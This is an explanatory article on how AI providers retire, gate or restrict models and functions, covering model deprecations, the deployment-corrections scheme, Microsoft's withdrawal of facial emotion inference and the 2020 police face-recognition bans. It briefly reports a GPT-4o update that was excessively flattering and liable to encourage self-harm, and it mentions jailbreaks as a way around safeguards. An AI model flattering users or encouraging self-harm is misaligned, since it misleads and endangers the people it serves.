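# Withdrawing or restricting AI capabilities after developers have built on them

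## What an AI provider can take back after release

Withdrawing an AI capability means ending access to a model, or to one of its functions, after people have begun to use it. The provider, the company that makes or hosts the model, may do this because the model has turned out to be dangerous, because a regulator demands it, or for commercial reasons. By then, other firms have often built products on the model. Providers' documentation calls these firms developers, though policy papers often use that word for the company that trains the model. The firms' software reaches the model through an API, an interface that sends requests to the model and returns its answers.

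Suppose a five-person firm sells a program that drafts sales emails using another company's model. When a salesperson asks for a draft, the firm's server sends the provider a request containing the model's name and a secret key that identifies the firm. *Claude API errors*, a reference page from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, lists the error codes the firm's software receives when a request is blocked. The software receives a 400 if the request relies on a function that newer models no longer support, a 401 if the provider has revoked the firm's key, and a 403 if the key works but does not cover the model. If the firm exceeds its permitted rate of use, it receives a 429, and Anthropic's software library waits and tries twice more before reporting a failure. After the provider shuts the model down, the software receives a 404, "not found", and the program keeps failing until someone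 changes the model's name in the code.

When a model is retired, what users see depends on how the firm wrote its program. For *When the Model Retires*, Kim (2026) searched GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, for changes that moved software off retired models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In one product, every outreach email failed with a 404 error. Other programs hid the error, including one for identifying dog breeds that returned "Golden Retriever" every time its request failed. Kim estimates that 82% of the moves came after the shutdown date, though not all of those programs had broken. Two people read a sample of the late changes and classed 40% as repairs to a live product and 45% as planned work with no breakage mentioned.

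### Who can cut off whom

The salesperson is the end user and has an agreement only with the firm. The firm may also get the model through a cloud reseller, such as Google or Amazon, which runs the provider's model on its own machines and bills for it. Resellers set their own retirement dates. Anthropic retired its model Claude 3 Haiku on its own API on 20 April 2026, while Google Cloud's *Partner model deprecations* lists 23 August as the shutdown date there. On Amazon's Bedrock service, according to AWS's *Model lifecycle*, requests fail after Amazon's end-of-life date unless the customer has a private arrangement with the provider. A model can therefore remain available through a reseller after the provider has retired it, so a provider that wants to withdraw a model everywhere needs its resellers to cooperate.

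The provider's control depends on who holds the model's weights, the numerical parameters that training produces, because anyone with a copy can run the model. With a hosted model, the provider or its cloud partner keeps the only copies. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists monitoring, rate limits, revoking access, updating safeguards, investigating abuse and discontinuing the model among the powers of such a host. Once someone downloads the weights, the provider loses all of these powers over that copy.

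*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside evaluators found the new version excessively flattering and liable to encourage self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It had no such option with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month, because taking down the official copy does not affect the copies already made.

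The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a spectrum of release options, from most to least restricted: models nobody outside the company can use, models available only in an app or through an API, APIs that let customers fine-tune a model (train it further for their own purposes), and downloadable weights. A provider can reverse any of these steps except releasing the weights.

### Five kinds of correction

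In *Deployment corrections*, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) sorted the actions a provider can take on a released model into five kinds. Writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, they focused on catastrophic dangers that testing before release misses, or that appear later when users find ways to get more out of a model. They based their approach on how computer-security teams handle break-ins.

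A provider can restrict who uses its models. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying models to the coding tool Cursor, which Elon Musk's company SpaceX had bought. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition*, gives the cut-off date as 12 November and notes that Cursor already offered Grok 4.5, a model built with Musk's own AI business. A provider can also limit a capability to users who meet stated conditions, which is called gating. For example, OpenAI's *Changelog* for August 2026 lists two tiers of access to its cybersecurity models for "approved defenders".

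A provider can limit how often customers use a model without cutting off their access. O'Brien and colleagues imagine a company that raises the number of prompts a customer may send per hour. Autonomous programs that used to hit the cap a few minutes into each hour become practical, and somebody uses them to destabilise a small country's government. The company then restores the old cap for everyone except customers it had listed beforehand, such as emergency services.

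Restrictions on capabilities or features remove part of what the model does. In February 2024 Google paused the generation of images of people in its Gemini model after a problem with the content. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) cites this as a small-scale emergency response. Other restrictions include filters on the model's output, a shorter context window (the amount of text the model can take into account at once), an end to fine-tuning, and attempts to train a dangerous ability out of the model. O'Brien and colleagues note that training on human feedback steers a model away from certain answers without deleting the underlying ability, so the weights may still contain a function that the product no longer offers.

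A restriction on use cases limits the purposes a model can be used for. A provider's terms might forbid putting the model in self-driving cars, for example, where a failure could kill someone. The provider can seldom tell from a single request what a customer is building, so O'Brien and colleagues say that such a rule needs "know your customer" checks, the kind of identity checks banks use. These are easier to run on paying customers than on the people who use a developer's product, whom the provider may be unable to identify.

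Finally, a shutdown can range from pulling a model off the market to cutting the power or destroying the weights. Microsoft took down its chatbot Tay 16 hours after launch in 2016 because of its toxic messages, and Meta withdrew Galactica, a model for scientific text, after three days in 2022 because it made things up. O'Brien and colleagues note that neither had been up long enough for other products to depend on it, and they worry that companies will hesitate more to shut down a model that many products depend on. A shutdown can also be temporary, as with Anthropic's 18-day suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

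Providers use other terms for routine shutdowns. Deprecation is the announcement that a model or function will close on a later date, and retirement is the closure itself, after which requests fail or go to another model. Companies use the label "legacy" differently. In Anthropic's *Model deprecations* it means that a model receives no more updates and might be deprecated later, while on Amazon Bedrock it means that the model's retirement is already scheduled. OpenAI labels retired models "shutdown", the word that the 2023 scheme uses for its most drastic measure.

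### Carrying out a correction

The other half of the scheme is a four-stage procedure: preparation, monitoring, execution and follow-up. One of the report's examples, a user designing a dangerous new pathogen with a model's help, illustrates most of it.

During preparation, the provider decides what evidence will trigger which response. Here the trigger is proof that someone is using the model for such a design. The provider would then hold an emergency meeting, after which only safety-critical customers would keep the model and everyone else would drop to the previous generation. Sending requests to a different, usually weaker, model is called a fallback. The provider also decides who may give the order. O'Brien and colleagues mention the cord that any Toyota worker could pull to halt the production line. The provider also writes into its contracts that it may restrict the model and that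 customers in critical fields must have a backup.

The company monitors a deployed model through usage data, repeated tests, outside researchers and the press. Staff then separate real incidents from authorised tests and false alarms. If the threshold for an alarm is too low, staff learn to ignore alarms, or the company pulls a model for no reason.

The provider first tries to contain the problem. Disabling the user's account may be enough, but if the user has already circulated the design, containment has failed and the provider can only prevent a repeat. It then repairs the model, which may take much longer. Meanwhile, it moves customers who cannot go without service to an older model, ordinary software or human operators. It tests the model before returning it to service, notifies customers and perhaps refunds them, and investigates why earlier checks missed the problem.

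O'Brien and colleagues exclude open-weight models, calling the restrictions "largely unenforceable" there. The partial exception is large-scale use, which needs rented computers. A cloud company can switch off a harmful service on its own machines even when the weights are public, but it cannot stop someone with enough hardware at home. Hosted models that are stolen or leaked are also hard to restrict, so O'Brien and colleagues make continued control over access a precondition for all the other measures.

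The scheme was a proposal that relied mostly on invented scenarios instead of evidence, and later writers have taken it up more than they have tested it. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024), which describes the 2023 report as earlier work by the same authors, places the five corrections within a wider system of layered defences. The main criticism came from other researchers. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) observes that the scheme addresses company structure and procedure but does not solve the engineering problem, since nobody had worked out how to shut down a model with the least disruption to the services that call it. The paper also notes that shutdowns and repairs conflict with the needs of researchers who require the same model to stay available and unchanged so that they can repeat an experiment.

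*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates twenty mechanisms for monitoring, verifying and controlling models in use. Fifteen use technology that a major provider already runs in its commercial service. But the ratings assume that the company serving the model cooperates and that the user has low to medium skill. Ansari rates none of the twenty adequate against a capable state that runs the model itself.

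Most of the developers in Kim's data had not built a fallback that a provider could count on in an emergency. Only 3% of the moves away from retired models occurred in software that already sent its requests through an intermediate layer, the usual arrangement for switching between models, and 70% of those moves still came after the shutdown date. The sample consists of public code, much of it from small projects, and a hospital or a power company may well prepare better.

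### Reasons for withdrawing a model

OpenAI reversed the GPT-4o update because the new version could harm people, but many recorded withdrawals had other motives. Some are legal. OpenAI blocked access from Italy in 2023 after the country's data-protection authority moved against ChatGPT. Public pressure was a major factor in the withdrawal of Tay, whose racist messages made the news within a day. Ordinary retirements are driven by cost, because old models occupy computers that new ones need. Anthropic states that it retires models "to ensure capacity for new model releases". Providers may also withdraw models for product strategy alone. In a 2026 *Deprecation notice*, OpenAI said a batch of shutdowns was meant to improve reliability and "simplify model selection".

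Providers can have mixed motives for withdrawing access, and outsiders often have only the company's word for them. OpenAI said it decided to stop supplying Cursor because it lacked confidence that SpaceX would keep to its service agreements (Kitson, *OpenAI stops supplying AI models to SpaceX subsidiary Cursor*, 2026). But Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had been at odds for years, and Musk's $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI had gone to trial earlier that year (Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI To Cut off AI Models For Spacex-Owned Cursor, Escalating Feud*, 2026). Sometimes the company offers no explanation. OpenAI's policy promises at least six months' notice for its generally available models unless safety or legal compliance requires less, but *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) notes that it gave three months' notice for GPT-4.1 without stating a reason.

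Retiring a model to save computing power is weak evidence that a company would remove a dangerous capability. The retirement frees machines for a newer product, the replacement is usually on sale already, and most customers stay. In Kim's data, only 8% of the moves went to a different provider. A dangerous capability, however, may be what customers are paying for, and the company may have no safe substitute and a rival ready to sell the capability. A long record of orderly retirements shows that a company can switch a model off and warn people first, but not that it would do so at a loss.

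The criteria for judging any withdrawal are burden, enforceability and credibility. The burden may fall on the provider as lost revenue, on developers as rewritten code, or on end users who lose a service, and it can be very uneven. Kim found that leaving a retired model took a median of six added lines of code in simple programs and 693 in those built on fine-tuned models. Enforceability depends on whether the capability becomes unavailable to the people the provider meant to stop. They may get around the safeguards with a cleverly worded prompt (a jailbreak), buy from a reseller, run a downloaded copy, or switch to a competitor's model (substitution). Credibility depends on whether people expect the provider to do what it says next time. A developer deciding whether to build on a model has to guess if the promised notice will be given, while a customer tempted to misuse it will consider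 whether the provider would really close the account and lose the revenue.

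## Removing one function: Microsoft and emotion inference from faces

In June 2022 Microsoft announced that it would remove several functions from the Azure Face API, a hosted service that detects and analyzes human faces in pictures, and keep selling the rest. The functions estimated a person's emotion, gender and age from the face, and described smiles, facial hair, hair and makeup. The emotion function had been available to developers for more than five years.

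### What the API returned

A developer's software sends a picture to the API's Detect operation. According to Microsoft's *Face detection, attributes, and input data*, the operation returns the coordinates of a rectangle around each face. The developer can also request an ID for the face, the positions of 27 landmarks such as the pupils and the tip of the nose, and attributes, which are properties the API predicts from the image. Attributes include qualities of the picture, such as blur and exposure, and things a person is wearing, such as glasses or a mask. Until the withdrawal, developers could also request attributes that described the person.

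The API returned most of these as scores. Packt, a publisher of programming books, printed part of the API's response to one photograph, with scores of 0.01 for baldness, 1.0 for blond hair, 0.87 for brown hair and 0.018 for a smile. The API also scored eight emotion labels: anger, contempt, disgust, fear, happiness, neutral, sadness and surprise.

The emotion scores were easy to misread. In *The Face API*, a video lesson for people studying for a Microsoft exam, the instructor calls them confidence levels but then says that a score closer to one means a stronger emotion. A confidence of 0.9 for sadness means that "sadness" is very probably the right label for the face, but it doesn't measure how sad the person is. A developer who followed the lesson could have built a product that used the scores to rank people by sadness.

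According to its change log, Microsoft added the emotion attribute in March 2017 and the hair and makeup attributes that May. It reported improving its gender predictions in 2018 and its age predictions in 2019, three years before it withdrew these functions.

### Retired functions and gated ones

Microsoft closed the seven attributes to new customers on 21 June 2022, the day of the announcement. Existing customers had until 30 June 2023 to stop using them. Sarah Bird, a product manager in Azure's AI unit, gave both dates in a Microsoft blog post.

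On the same day, Microsoft put conditions on face recognition, which establishes who somebody is, but did not retire it. Its two functions are verification, which compares one face with one trusted picture, and identification, which searches a collection of stored faces for a match. Microsoft's *What is the Azure Face service?* gives the example of a banking app that verifies a customer by checking a new selfie against their photo ID. Identification can be used, for instance, to open a door for anyone on the staff. New customers now had to apply for these functions, and existing customers needed approval by 30 June 2023, the day the attributes were due to be removed.

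Some reporters confused the features Microsoft was retiring with those it was putting behind registration. Brandon How (2022), in *Microsoft retires facial analysis capability under responsible AI*, wrote that Microsoft was retiring its identify and verify features. Microsoft's notice to customers, *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for Facial Recognition* (2022), lists those two features under registration and only the seven attributes and an unrelated data-transfer tool under retirement. TechRadar's *Microsoft doesn't want AI recognizing your emotions anymore* likewise reported that Azure Face was, for the most part, losing its "emotional and facial recognition abilities".

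A bank that matched selfies to ID cards had to fill in a form, while a firm that sorted faces by mood had to drop the feature or find another supplier. Some customers were unsure which case applied to them. Three months before the deadline, one asked on Microsoft Q&A (2023), the company's support forum, whether the default detection model would stop working even for simple face authentication. A Microsoft employee replied that the company would remove the emotion function but keep the permitted attributes in the model.

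Microsoft later relaxed part of the retirement. Its current documentation describes only emotion and gender as retired. Age, smile, facial hair, hair and makeup are "limited", and customers with a responsible use for them can email the Face team to request access.

| Function | Announcement of June 2022 | Current documentation |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion, gender | Retired | Retired |
| Age, smile, facial hair, hair, makeup | Retired | Limited, available on request |
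| Verification, identification | Approval required | Approval required |
| Blur, exposure, glasses, head pose, landmarks | Open to all, no application | Offered, under a notice that limits the Face service to managed customers and partners |

Microsoft's change log still describes all seven attributes as retired, but signs of a looser policy appeared within months of the announcement. In September 2022, a developer asked how to classify and count people by age and gender. A Microsoft employee replied on Microsoft Q&A (2022) that the company would soon retire the functions, but that new customers who needed them should submit an application form.

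The 2022 announcement was a reliable guide to what would happen to emotion and gender, but not to the rest of the service. For example, a firm selling a photo booth that takes the picture when everyone's smile score is high enough would, if it believed the announcement, have spent part of the following year replacing the smile function. It might have been able to keep the function by asking. Microsoft also restricted more than it had announced. Bird wrote that basic face detection would stay generally available without an application, but the notice now at the head of the documentation restricts the whole service to "managed" customers, who deal directly with Microsoft's account teams.

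### Microsoft's reasons and the science behind them

Microsoft withdrew the function because of a new version of its internal rules, the Responsible AI Standard. In Microsoft (2022), Natasha Crampton, the company's chief responsible AI officer, explained that the rules require a system to be suitable for the problem it is meant to solve. Emotion inference did not meet that requirement. Experts had told the company that scientists do not agree on what an emotion is, and that the link between expression and feeling does not generalize well across uses, regions and populations. Crampton also cited privacy, and Bird added that people could misuse the attributes for stereotyping, discrimination or the unfair denial of services.

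Some of these objections concern accuracy and others concern harm, and they do not apply equally to all seven attributes. Microsoft did not dispute that software can detect a beard, for example. In Jordan News' *Microsoft plans to eliminate face analysis tools in push for ‘responsible AI’* (2022), a reprinted New York Times story, Crampton accepted that age, gender, hair and smile detection could help blind people understand pictures, but the company worried about offering profiling tools to the general public. Crampton also objected that the gender function sorted everyone into two categories, "and that's not consistent with our values."

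The scientific argument is mainly about emotion. Software of this kind draws on the psychologist Paul Ekman's claim that humans express six basic emotions: anger, surprise, disgust, joy, fear and sadness. Microsoft's labels were those six plus contempt and neutral. In the Emotional AI Lab's *Statement about Microsoft's new "Responsible AI Standard"*, Andrew McStay, who studies the field, breaks the theory into three assertions, that emotion is biologically based, that facial expressions are universal across cultures, and that an inner feeling causes the outward expression. He considers the causal link the most important. If that link is weak, software can measure the position of a mouth quite well and still be wrong about the feeling.

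A scientific review quoted in a VentureBeat article on Amazon's face-analysis service found no support for the common assumption that an observer can readily infer someone's emotional state from facial movements. The review found that people do not always express the same emotion in the same way, and that the same expression does not reliably indicate the same emotion. People can also feel several emotions at once, or put on an expression deliberately.

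In a hypothetical case, an employer films 100 job interviews, and ten of the candidates are angry. Four of the ten scowl. Nine of the other 90 also scowl, because they are concentrating or the light is in their eyes. Software that detects every scowl and labels it "anger" will flag 13 people, nine of them wrongly, and will miss six who are angry. A better camera or more training pictures would not help, because the software already detects every scowl and the error comes from treating a scowl as anger.

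Fortune reported in 2022 that companies had used software that infers emotions from faces to monitor applicants in job interviews. Cultural differences make the problem worse, because the errors may fall more heavily on some groups than others. A candidate whose normal expression the software classifies as unfriendly would lose points in every interview that used it and probably never learn why.

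Critics had been making these arguments for years. In a 2021 interview covered by Biometric Update, the scholar Kate Crawford called the idea of reading thoughts and intentions from faces deeply flawed. Biometric Update noted that Microsoft had worked on emotion recognition since at least 2015. Microsoft could justify its 2022 decision without a new discovery, but it needed an internal rule under which the old criticism counted against a product already on sale.

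McStay points out a weakness in basing policy on the accuracy argument. Companies are trying to improve their guesses by combining facial expressions with heart rate, location and the people nearby. This may not work, but if it did, a provider that had withdrawn emotion inference only because it was inaccurate would have no reason left to withhold it. An employee might object even more strongly to a manager who could read feelings correctly. McStay therefore wants the debate to include human rights such as mental integrity, which would count against an accurate system too.

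### What the decision left out

Crampton wrote that Microsoft would not provide "open-ended API access" to technology purported to infer emotional states from faces. This commitment was narrow, because Microsoft kept the functions for its own use. Bird wrote that the company would continue building them into accessibility products such as Seeing AI, a phone app that describes people and objects to users with visual impairments.

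The exception is reasonable if the danger lies in who uses the function and why. A blind person who hears that a friend looks sad can ask the friend, and a wrong guess does little harm, whereas an applicant whom software has marked down for anger has no similar chance to correct the mistake. The exception is harder to defend against the scientific objection, because a smile is no better as evidence of happiness in an app for blind people than it is elsewhere. The exception also favours Microsoft over other developers, because a small firm making a competing app for blind users could no longer get emotion or gender from Azure, while Microsoft could keep both in its own app.

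McStay thought Microsoft had promised less than the headlines suggested. The retirement applied only to Azure Face, and Crampton's further commitment to "carefully analyze" all systems that claim to infer emotion was much weaker than a promise to stop developing them. Microsoft had filed a 2020 patent for a system that would score meetings partly on participants' expressions and physiological states, and it had worked on a tool that picks out expressive audience members for the speaker in a video call. McStay wanted a company-wide halt and suspected that the Azure retirement was "an easy win", since the product did not work and was hurting the company's reputation.

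Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, told the New York Times that companies may have realised that some face-analysis systems were not worth much commercially. He expected them to keep invasive technologies that earn a lot, such as targeted advertising. Microsoft could not say how many users the retired features had. That may mean the features were of minor importance, or only that the company did not count their users or did not want to publish the number. The Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, a New York privacy group, welcomed the removal in S.T.O.P. (2022) and called on Microsoft to stop selling any biased products, including its policing software.

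The case offers only limited evidence about credibility, because Microsoft gave up a function that rested on doubtful science and apparently had modest sales. The company did withdraw emotion and gender inference, and its documentation still lists both as retired.

Microsoft has since extended the rule. The *Code of conduct for Azure AI Vision Face API* forbids customers to use the service to infer a person's gender or emotional state. Microsoft's broader AI code of conduct forbids inferring emotional states from physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, including speech patterns, which covers some of the methods McStay was worried about. The broader code does not count age range, hair colour or the position of the mouth as sensitive attributes. A developer with approval may therefore record that a person is smiling but not infer that the person is happy. Although Microsoft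 can withhold emotion scores, it has little means of checking whether customers infer emotions themselves.

### Whether customers could get the function elsewhere

Amazon sells a close substitute in Rekognition, its image-analysis service, which still returns an emotion for each face with a confidence from 0 to 100, according to AWS's *Emotion*. The possible values are happy, sad, angry, confused, disgusted, surprised, calm, fear and unknown. Six of Microsoft's eight labels have a direct equivalent in this list, neutral is close to calm, and only contempt is missing.

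Amazon warns customers that the result "is not a determination of the person's internal emotional state" and that they should not use it as one. For example, someone pretending to look sad might not be sad. Amazon also prohibits any use that violates the EU's AI Act or other applicable law. It accepts much of the scientific criticism but still sells the function as a description of how a face looks. Such a description can be used harmlessly, for instance to find the cheerful pictures in a photo album. However, the field in the reply is called "Emotion" and its value can be "SAD", and a developer in a hurry may not read the warning.

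Google also came close to withdrawing emotion inference. Claims Journal (2021) reported that Google's company-wide ethics panel had held back new emotion-reading services in 2020, partly because cultures associate facial cues with different feelings. The next year, another committee blocked 13 emotions planned for Google's cloud service, including embarrassment and contentment, and reviewed the four it had offered since 2015 (joy, sorrow, anger and surprise). Reuters' *Microsoft stops selling emotion-reading tech, limits face recognition* (2022) reported that Google was considering a replacement that would describe movements such as frowning without attaching an emotion to them.

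Google Cloud's Vision API still rates faces for the four original emotions. Its documentation shows a reply that rates each one on a verbal scale, with joy "very likely" and anger "very unlikely" for one sample face. The *Vision release notes* record an upgrade to face detection in December 2022 and no removal of the emotion ratings. Google Cloud's list of deprecated Vision features, updated in February 2026, contains only celebrity recognition and a text-reading product.

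Google has removed other labels from the same service. In February 2020 it replaced the labels "man" and "woman" with "person" for people in pictures, reasoning that appearance does not reveal gender. With emotion, it blocked the labels that no customer used yet but kept the ones already on sale. Google has not explained why, but the pattern fits the worry of O'Brien and colleagues that companies hesitate more to withdraw a function once other products depend on it.

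General image-reading models offer another way to infer emotions from faces. The Jerusalem Post's *Google developed artificial intelligence that "detects emotions"* reported that Google's PaliGemma 2, a model that writes captions and answers questions about pictures, can detect emotions after customisation. PaliGemma 2 is an open-weight model, so Google cannot withdraw the ability from existing copies. A hosted general model usually has no separate emotion field to delete, because users ask about the face in ordinary words. The provider has to restrict the ability through further training, filters or its terms of use.

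A developer who lost the function in June 2023 could therefore have replaced it, probably by rewriting the part of the program that called Azure and adjusting to a different set of labels. It is unknown how many did, since no survey of Azure's former emotion customers seems to exist and Microsoft gave no figure for them. Jisc's *Face Emotion Detection*, an online demonstration from a British education-technology body, runs on Amazon Rekognition and mentions that Microsoft was about to remove the function. It confirms that the alternative worked, but Jisc may never have used Microsoft's version. Some customers may have switched, and others may have dropped a feature that was not earning them much.

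### A rule for every provider

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has prohibited inferring people's emotions in workplaces and educational settings. There is an exception for medical and safety reasons, according to OpenAI's guidance to customers on the Act's prohibited practices. When Microsoft made its announcement, McStay described early drafts of the Act that would have classed emotion technology in those settings as high-risk, which is a lesser restriction than a ban.

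Microsoft withdrew its own emotion-inference function for almost every purpose worldwide. The EU bans emotion inference with any company's software, but only in workplaces and education, and only where European law applies. A German employer who wanted to monitor the mood of call-centre staff could quickly switch from Azure to Amazon's Rekognition, but would still be breaking the law. A market-research firm testing how viewers react to an advertisement falls outside the EU ban and could use Rekognition within Amazon's terms.

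A provider can remove a function more easily than it can enforce the ban. Amazon cannot tell from a picture of a face whether the person is an employee, a student or a paid volunteer in a study, so AWS puts the legal limit in its terms and relies on customers to follow it. Authorities can investigate an employer directly, but a cloud company rarely can. The safety exception may also lead to disputes, since an employer could describe stress monitoring as a way to prevent accidents.

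One advantage of a legal ban is that it is difficult to reverse quietly. Microsoft moved five attributes from "retired" to "limited" on its own, and developers could learn of the change only by reading the documentation. The EU would have to amend the Act in public to allow emotion inference in schools again.

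## Barring a class of customers: police use of face recognition

In June 2020, three American companies restricted their sales of face recognition within four days. Protests had spread across the country after a police officer in Minneapolis killed George Floyd, a Black man, and critics had long warned that the technology was less accurate for people of colour. IBM stopped selling its general-purpose software to anyone. Amazon and Microsoft kept selling theirs, but not to the police. Unlike Microsoft's later retirement of emotion inference, a ban on police use leaves the function running for other customers, so it works only if the provider knows who its users are and what they are doing.

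### What each company promised

IBM acted first, on 8 June, when its chief executive, Arvind Krishna, wrote to members of Congress that the company "no longer offers general purpose IBM facial recognition or analysis software", according to Axios' *IBM is exiting the face recognition business* (2020). Digital Trends' *IBM will no longer develop or research facial recognition tech* reported that IBM would also stop developing the technology. The promise applied to every customer, but only to "general purpose" software, which would normally mean a product that many customers can adapt. IBM could still build a face-matching system for a single client. In CRN's *Arvind Krishna*, he calls for a national dialogue on "whether and how" police should use the technology, which stops short of opposing all police use.

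Amazon followed on 10 June with a two-paragraph post, *We are implementing a one-year moratorium on police use of Rekognition*. The company barred police from using its face recognition for a year and hoped that Congress would pass rules in that time. It exempted organisations that rescue trafficking victims and reunite missing children with their families, naming Thorn, the International Center for Missing and Exploited Children, and Marinus Analytics. Vanian (2020) pointed out in *Amazon bars police from using its facial recognition technology for a year* that Marinus works with law enforcement. Police could therefore still benefit from the software through a partner.

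The next day, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the company would not sell face recognition to US police departments until the country had a national law "grounded in human rights", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Microsoft says it won’t sell facial recognition software to police without new* (2020). FedScoop reported that when Smith was asked for a firm answer about federal law enforcement, he promised only that Microsoft would not supply the technology where it would lead to bias against minorities and women.

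| Company | What it restricted | Who lost access | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | General-purpose face recognition and analysis | All customers | No end date |
| Amazon | Face recognition in Rekognition | Police | One year, later extended indefinitely |
| Microsoft | Sales of face recognition | US police departments | Until a national law |

Microsoft had no US police departments as customers for its face recognition software, so it gave up only future sales. Amazon did have police customers, though it never disclosed how many. SiliconANGLE (2020) reported at least two, in Florida and Oregon. The Oregon customer was the Washington County Sheriff's Office, where investigators compared faces from surveillance cameras with a database of old mug shots. Courthouse News reported that Amazon had not answered questions about whether its ban covered federal agencies.

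Amazon had been under pressure for two years. In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) ran photographs of members of Congress through Rekognition, and the software wrongly matched 28 of them to mug shots. Amazon replied that the ACLU had set the similarity threshold too low. Rekognition scores how similar two faces are, and the customer decides the minimum score that counts as a match. Lowering that threshold produces more correct matches but also more false ones. Amazon's defence was reasonable but incomplete, because a police department could choose the same low setting.

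### Why a limit on purpose is hard to enforce

Rekognition's face search does the same job as the identification function in Microsoft's Face service. It stores each face as a vector, a list of numbers, and returns the closest matches to a new picture in order of similarity. AWS's *Amazon Rekognition FAQs* suggests using it for building entry and bank payments. A detective searching mug shots for a suspect would use the same operations, and the request has no field for declaring a criminal investigation.

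Microsoft could remove emotion scores from every reply, but Amazon has to keep face search running for uses such as banking and building entry while working out which requests come from police. Anyone with an AWS account can sign up for the service. A city police department that opens an account in its own name is easy to find, but many departments buy software from contractors instead, which makes them harder to find.

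Suppose a firm sells an evidence-management program to 40 police departments and 200 insurance companies, and the program uses Rekognition to search for faces. Every request reaches Amazon under the firm's account. To enforce the ban, Amazon would have to learn who the firm's customers are and perhaps inspect the pictures they send. Inspection would be in tension with Amazon's privacy commitments, because Amazon promises in its terms to search a customer's face vectors only at the customer's direction, or as needed to run the service or obey the law.

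Amazon's terms allow police to use face comparison to find missing persons, so even a correctly identified police department may have a permitted reason to use the software. An officer might search for a missing teenager and later use the same account to search for a burglar. The purpose of each search would appear in the case file, which Amazon does not see.

Andy Jassy, who ran AWS at the time, described a system that depends on complaints. People who had suffered or witnessed misuse could document it and post it online or report it to an abuse hotline, and Amazon would cut off the customer if the complaint was convincing. Biometric Update's *Short Amazon’s facial recognition ban, go long on selling Rekognition to cops* objected that someone wrongly jailed would struggle to gather the evidence. They might not know that software had suggested their name to the police, let alone which company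 had made it.

Microsoft's restriction is broader. It has asked customers setting up its Face service to certify that the use is not "by or for" a US police department. The word "for" covers the contractor in the example, whom Amazon's wording does not clearly cover. But Microsoft still relies on customers to answer truthfully.

Biometric Update's *Amazon’s quiet rise as a power broker in police surveillance* describes emails from West Coast law enforcement agencies in which AWS staff promoted other companies' surveillance products to police. The products include Veritone's video search and face tracking. AWS staff also offered to help agencies apply for grants. This doesn't necessarily break the pause, which covers Amazon's own face comparison feature, but it means that Amazon can help a department obtain face technology while refusing to supply its own.

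### How Amazon's pause changed

Amazon's announcement of a pause on "police use of Amazon's facial recognition technology" didn't specify any kind of police work, so it seemed to cover all of it. According to Computer Weekly's *Amazon defends facial-recognition tech sale to FBI despite moratorium*, an archived copy of the service terms from 24 June 2020 did not mention the pause. The terms included it from 26 June, sixteen days after the announcement, but limited it to criminal investigations.

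In May 2021, shortly before the one-year pause was due to end, Amazon extended it until further notice. The company declined to explain the decision. A spokesperson told GeekWire that groups searching for trafficking victims still had access.

The narrower wording became important in January 2024, when reporters found an FBI project called Tyr in the US Justice Department's list of its AI uses. The FBI planned to use Rekognition on images and videos it had lawfully acquired, to find "nudity, weapons, explosives, and other identifying information". The entry did not mention face recognition. Rekognition has separate operations for recognising objects and comparing faces, so the FBI could search a seized laptop for pictures of guns without comparing any faces. But "other identifying information" could include a face, and the FBI declined to tell Computer Weekly which operations it could use.

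Amazon denied that it had relaxed the pause, which it said applied to police departments' use of face comparison in criminal investigations. It added that nothing in the department's disclosure showed a violation. Amazon's account of the pause fairly described the terms, but not the original announcement. Computer Weekly had also asked whether the pause extended to federal agencies such as the FBI, and Amazon's published reply left this unclear. The listing shows that a federal agency was using or preparing to use the product, but not that the FBI compared faces with it.

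Charles Forrest, a former Amazon employee, made a more direct accusation in a British employment case, claiming that Amazon had sold Rekognition's face recognition to British law enforcement. According to court documents, the Police National Database had used it on millions of mug shots, but Biometric Update's *AWS says it’s keeping its word on cops’ use of Rekognition* describes those documents as unverified. Amazon at first responded mainly that its pause was not a legal obligation, and later denied breaking it. The tribunal had not ruled when the article was published, so the claim is weak evidence of a breach. Amazon's first response is more informative because it describes the legal position correctly. Amazon imposed the pause on itself, and a person harmed by a prohibited sale could not easily sue the company for breaking it.

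In its service terms of May 2026, AWS still states that it "has implemented a moratorium" on police departments' use of face comparison in criminal investigations, and the exception for missing persons remains. The same terms set rules for a "Law Enforcement Agency" that uses face comparison in such investigations. A trained person must independently examine the evidence before anyone acts on a match in a way that could affect civil liberties, and the agency must publish a description of how it uses the technology. Sustained surveillance of a specific person requires independent review, such as a warrant, except in an emergency that threatens death or serious harm.

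These rules would have little purpose if the pause covered every law enforcement agency. The more natural reading is that it bars city police but leaves some other agencies, perhaps including the FBI, free to use the feature now, even to investigate the same crime. Amazon may instead have kept the rules for when it lifts the pause. The terms define "Law Enforcement Agency" but not "police department", so it is unclear whether the pause covers a sheriff's office.

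### IBM and Microsoft after 2020

In August 2023 The Verge and the British newsroom Liberty Investigates reported that IBM had signed a £54.7 million contract with Britain's Home Office to develop a biometrics platform for police and immigration officials. The platform would match fingerprints and, in a later stage, faces. IBM responded that the work was consistent with its 2020 commitment. It said it no longer offered general-purpose face recognition, and that the platform could not take in video and so could not pick out faces in a crowd.

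The contract fits the wording of Krishna's letter, because a system built for one government department is not general-purpose software, and searching stored photographs for a suspect is different from mass surveillance. But headlines such as Axios's had led many people to think IBM was leaving face recognition altogether, and they would not have expected it to build a face-matching system for police three years later. IBM had given up a product that developers could build on, but it could still take large government contracts.

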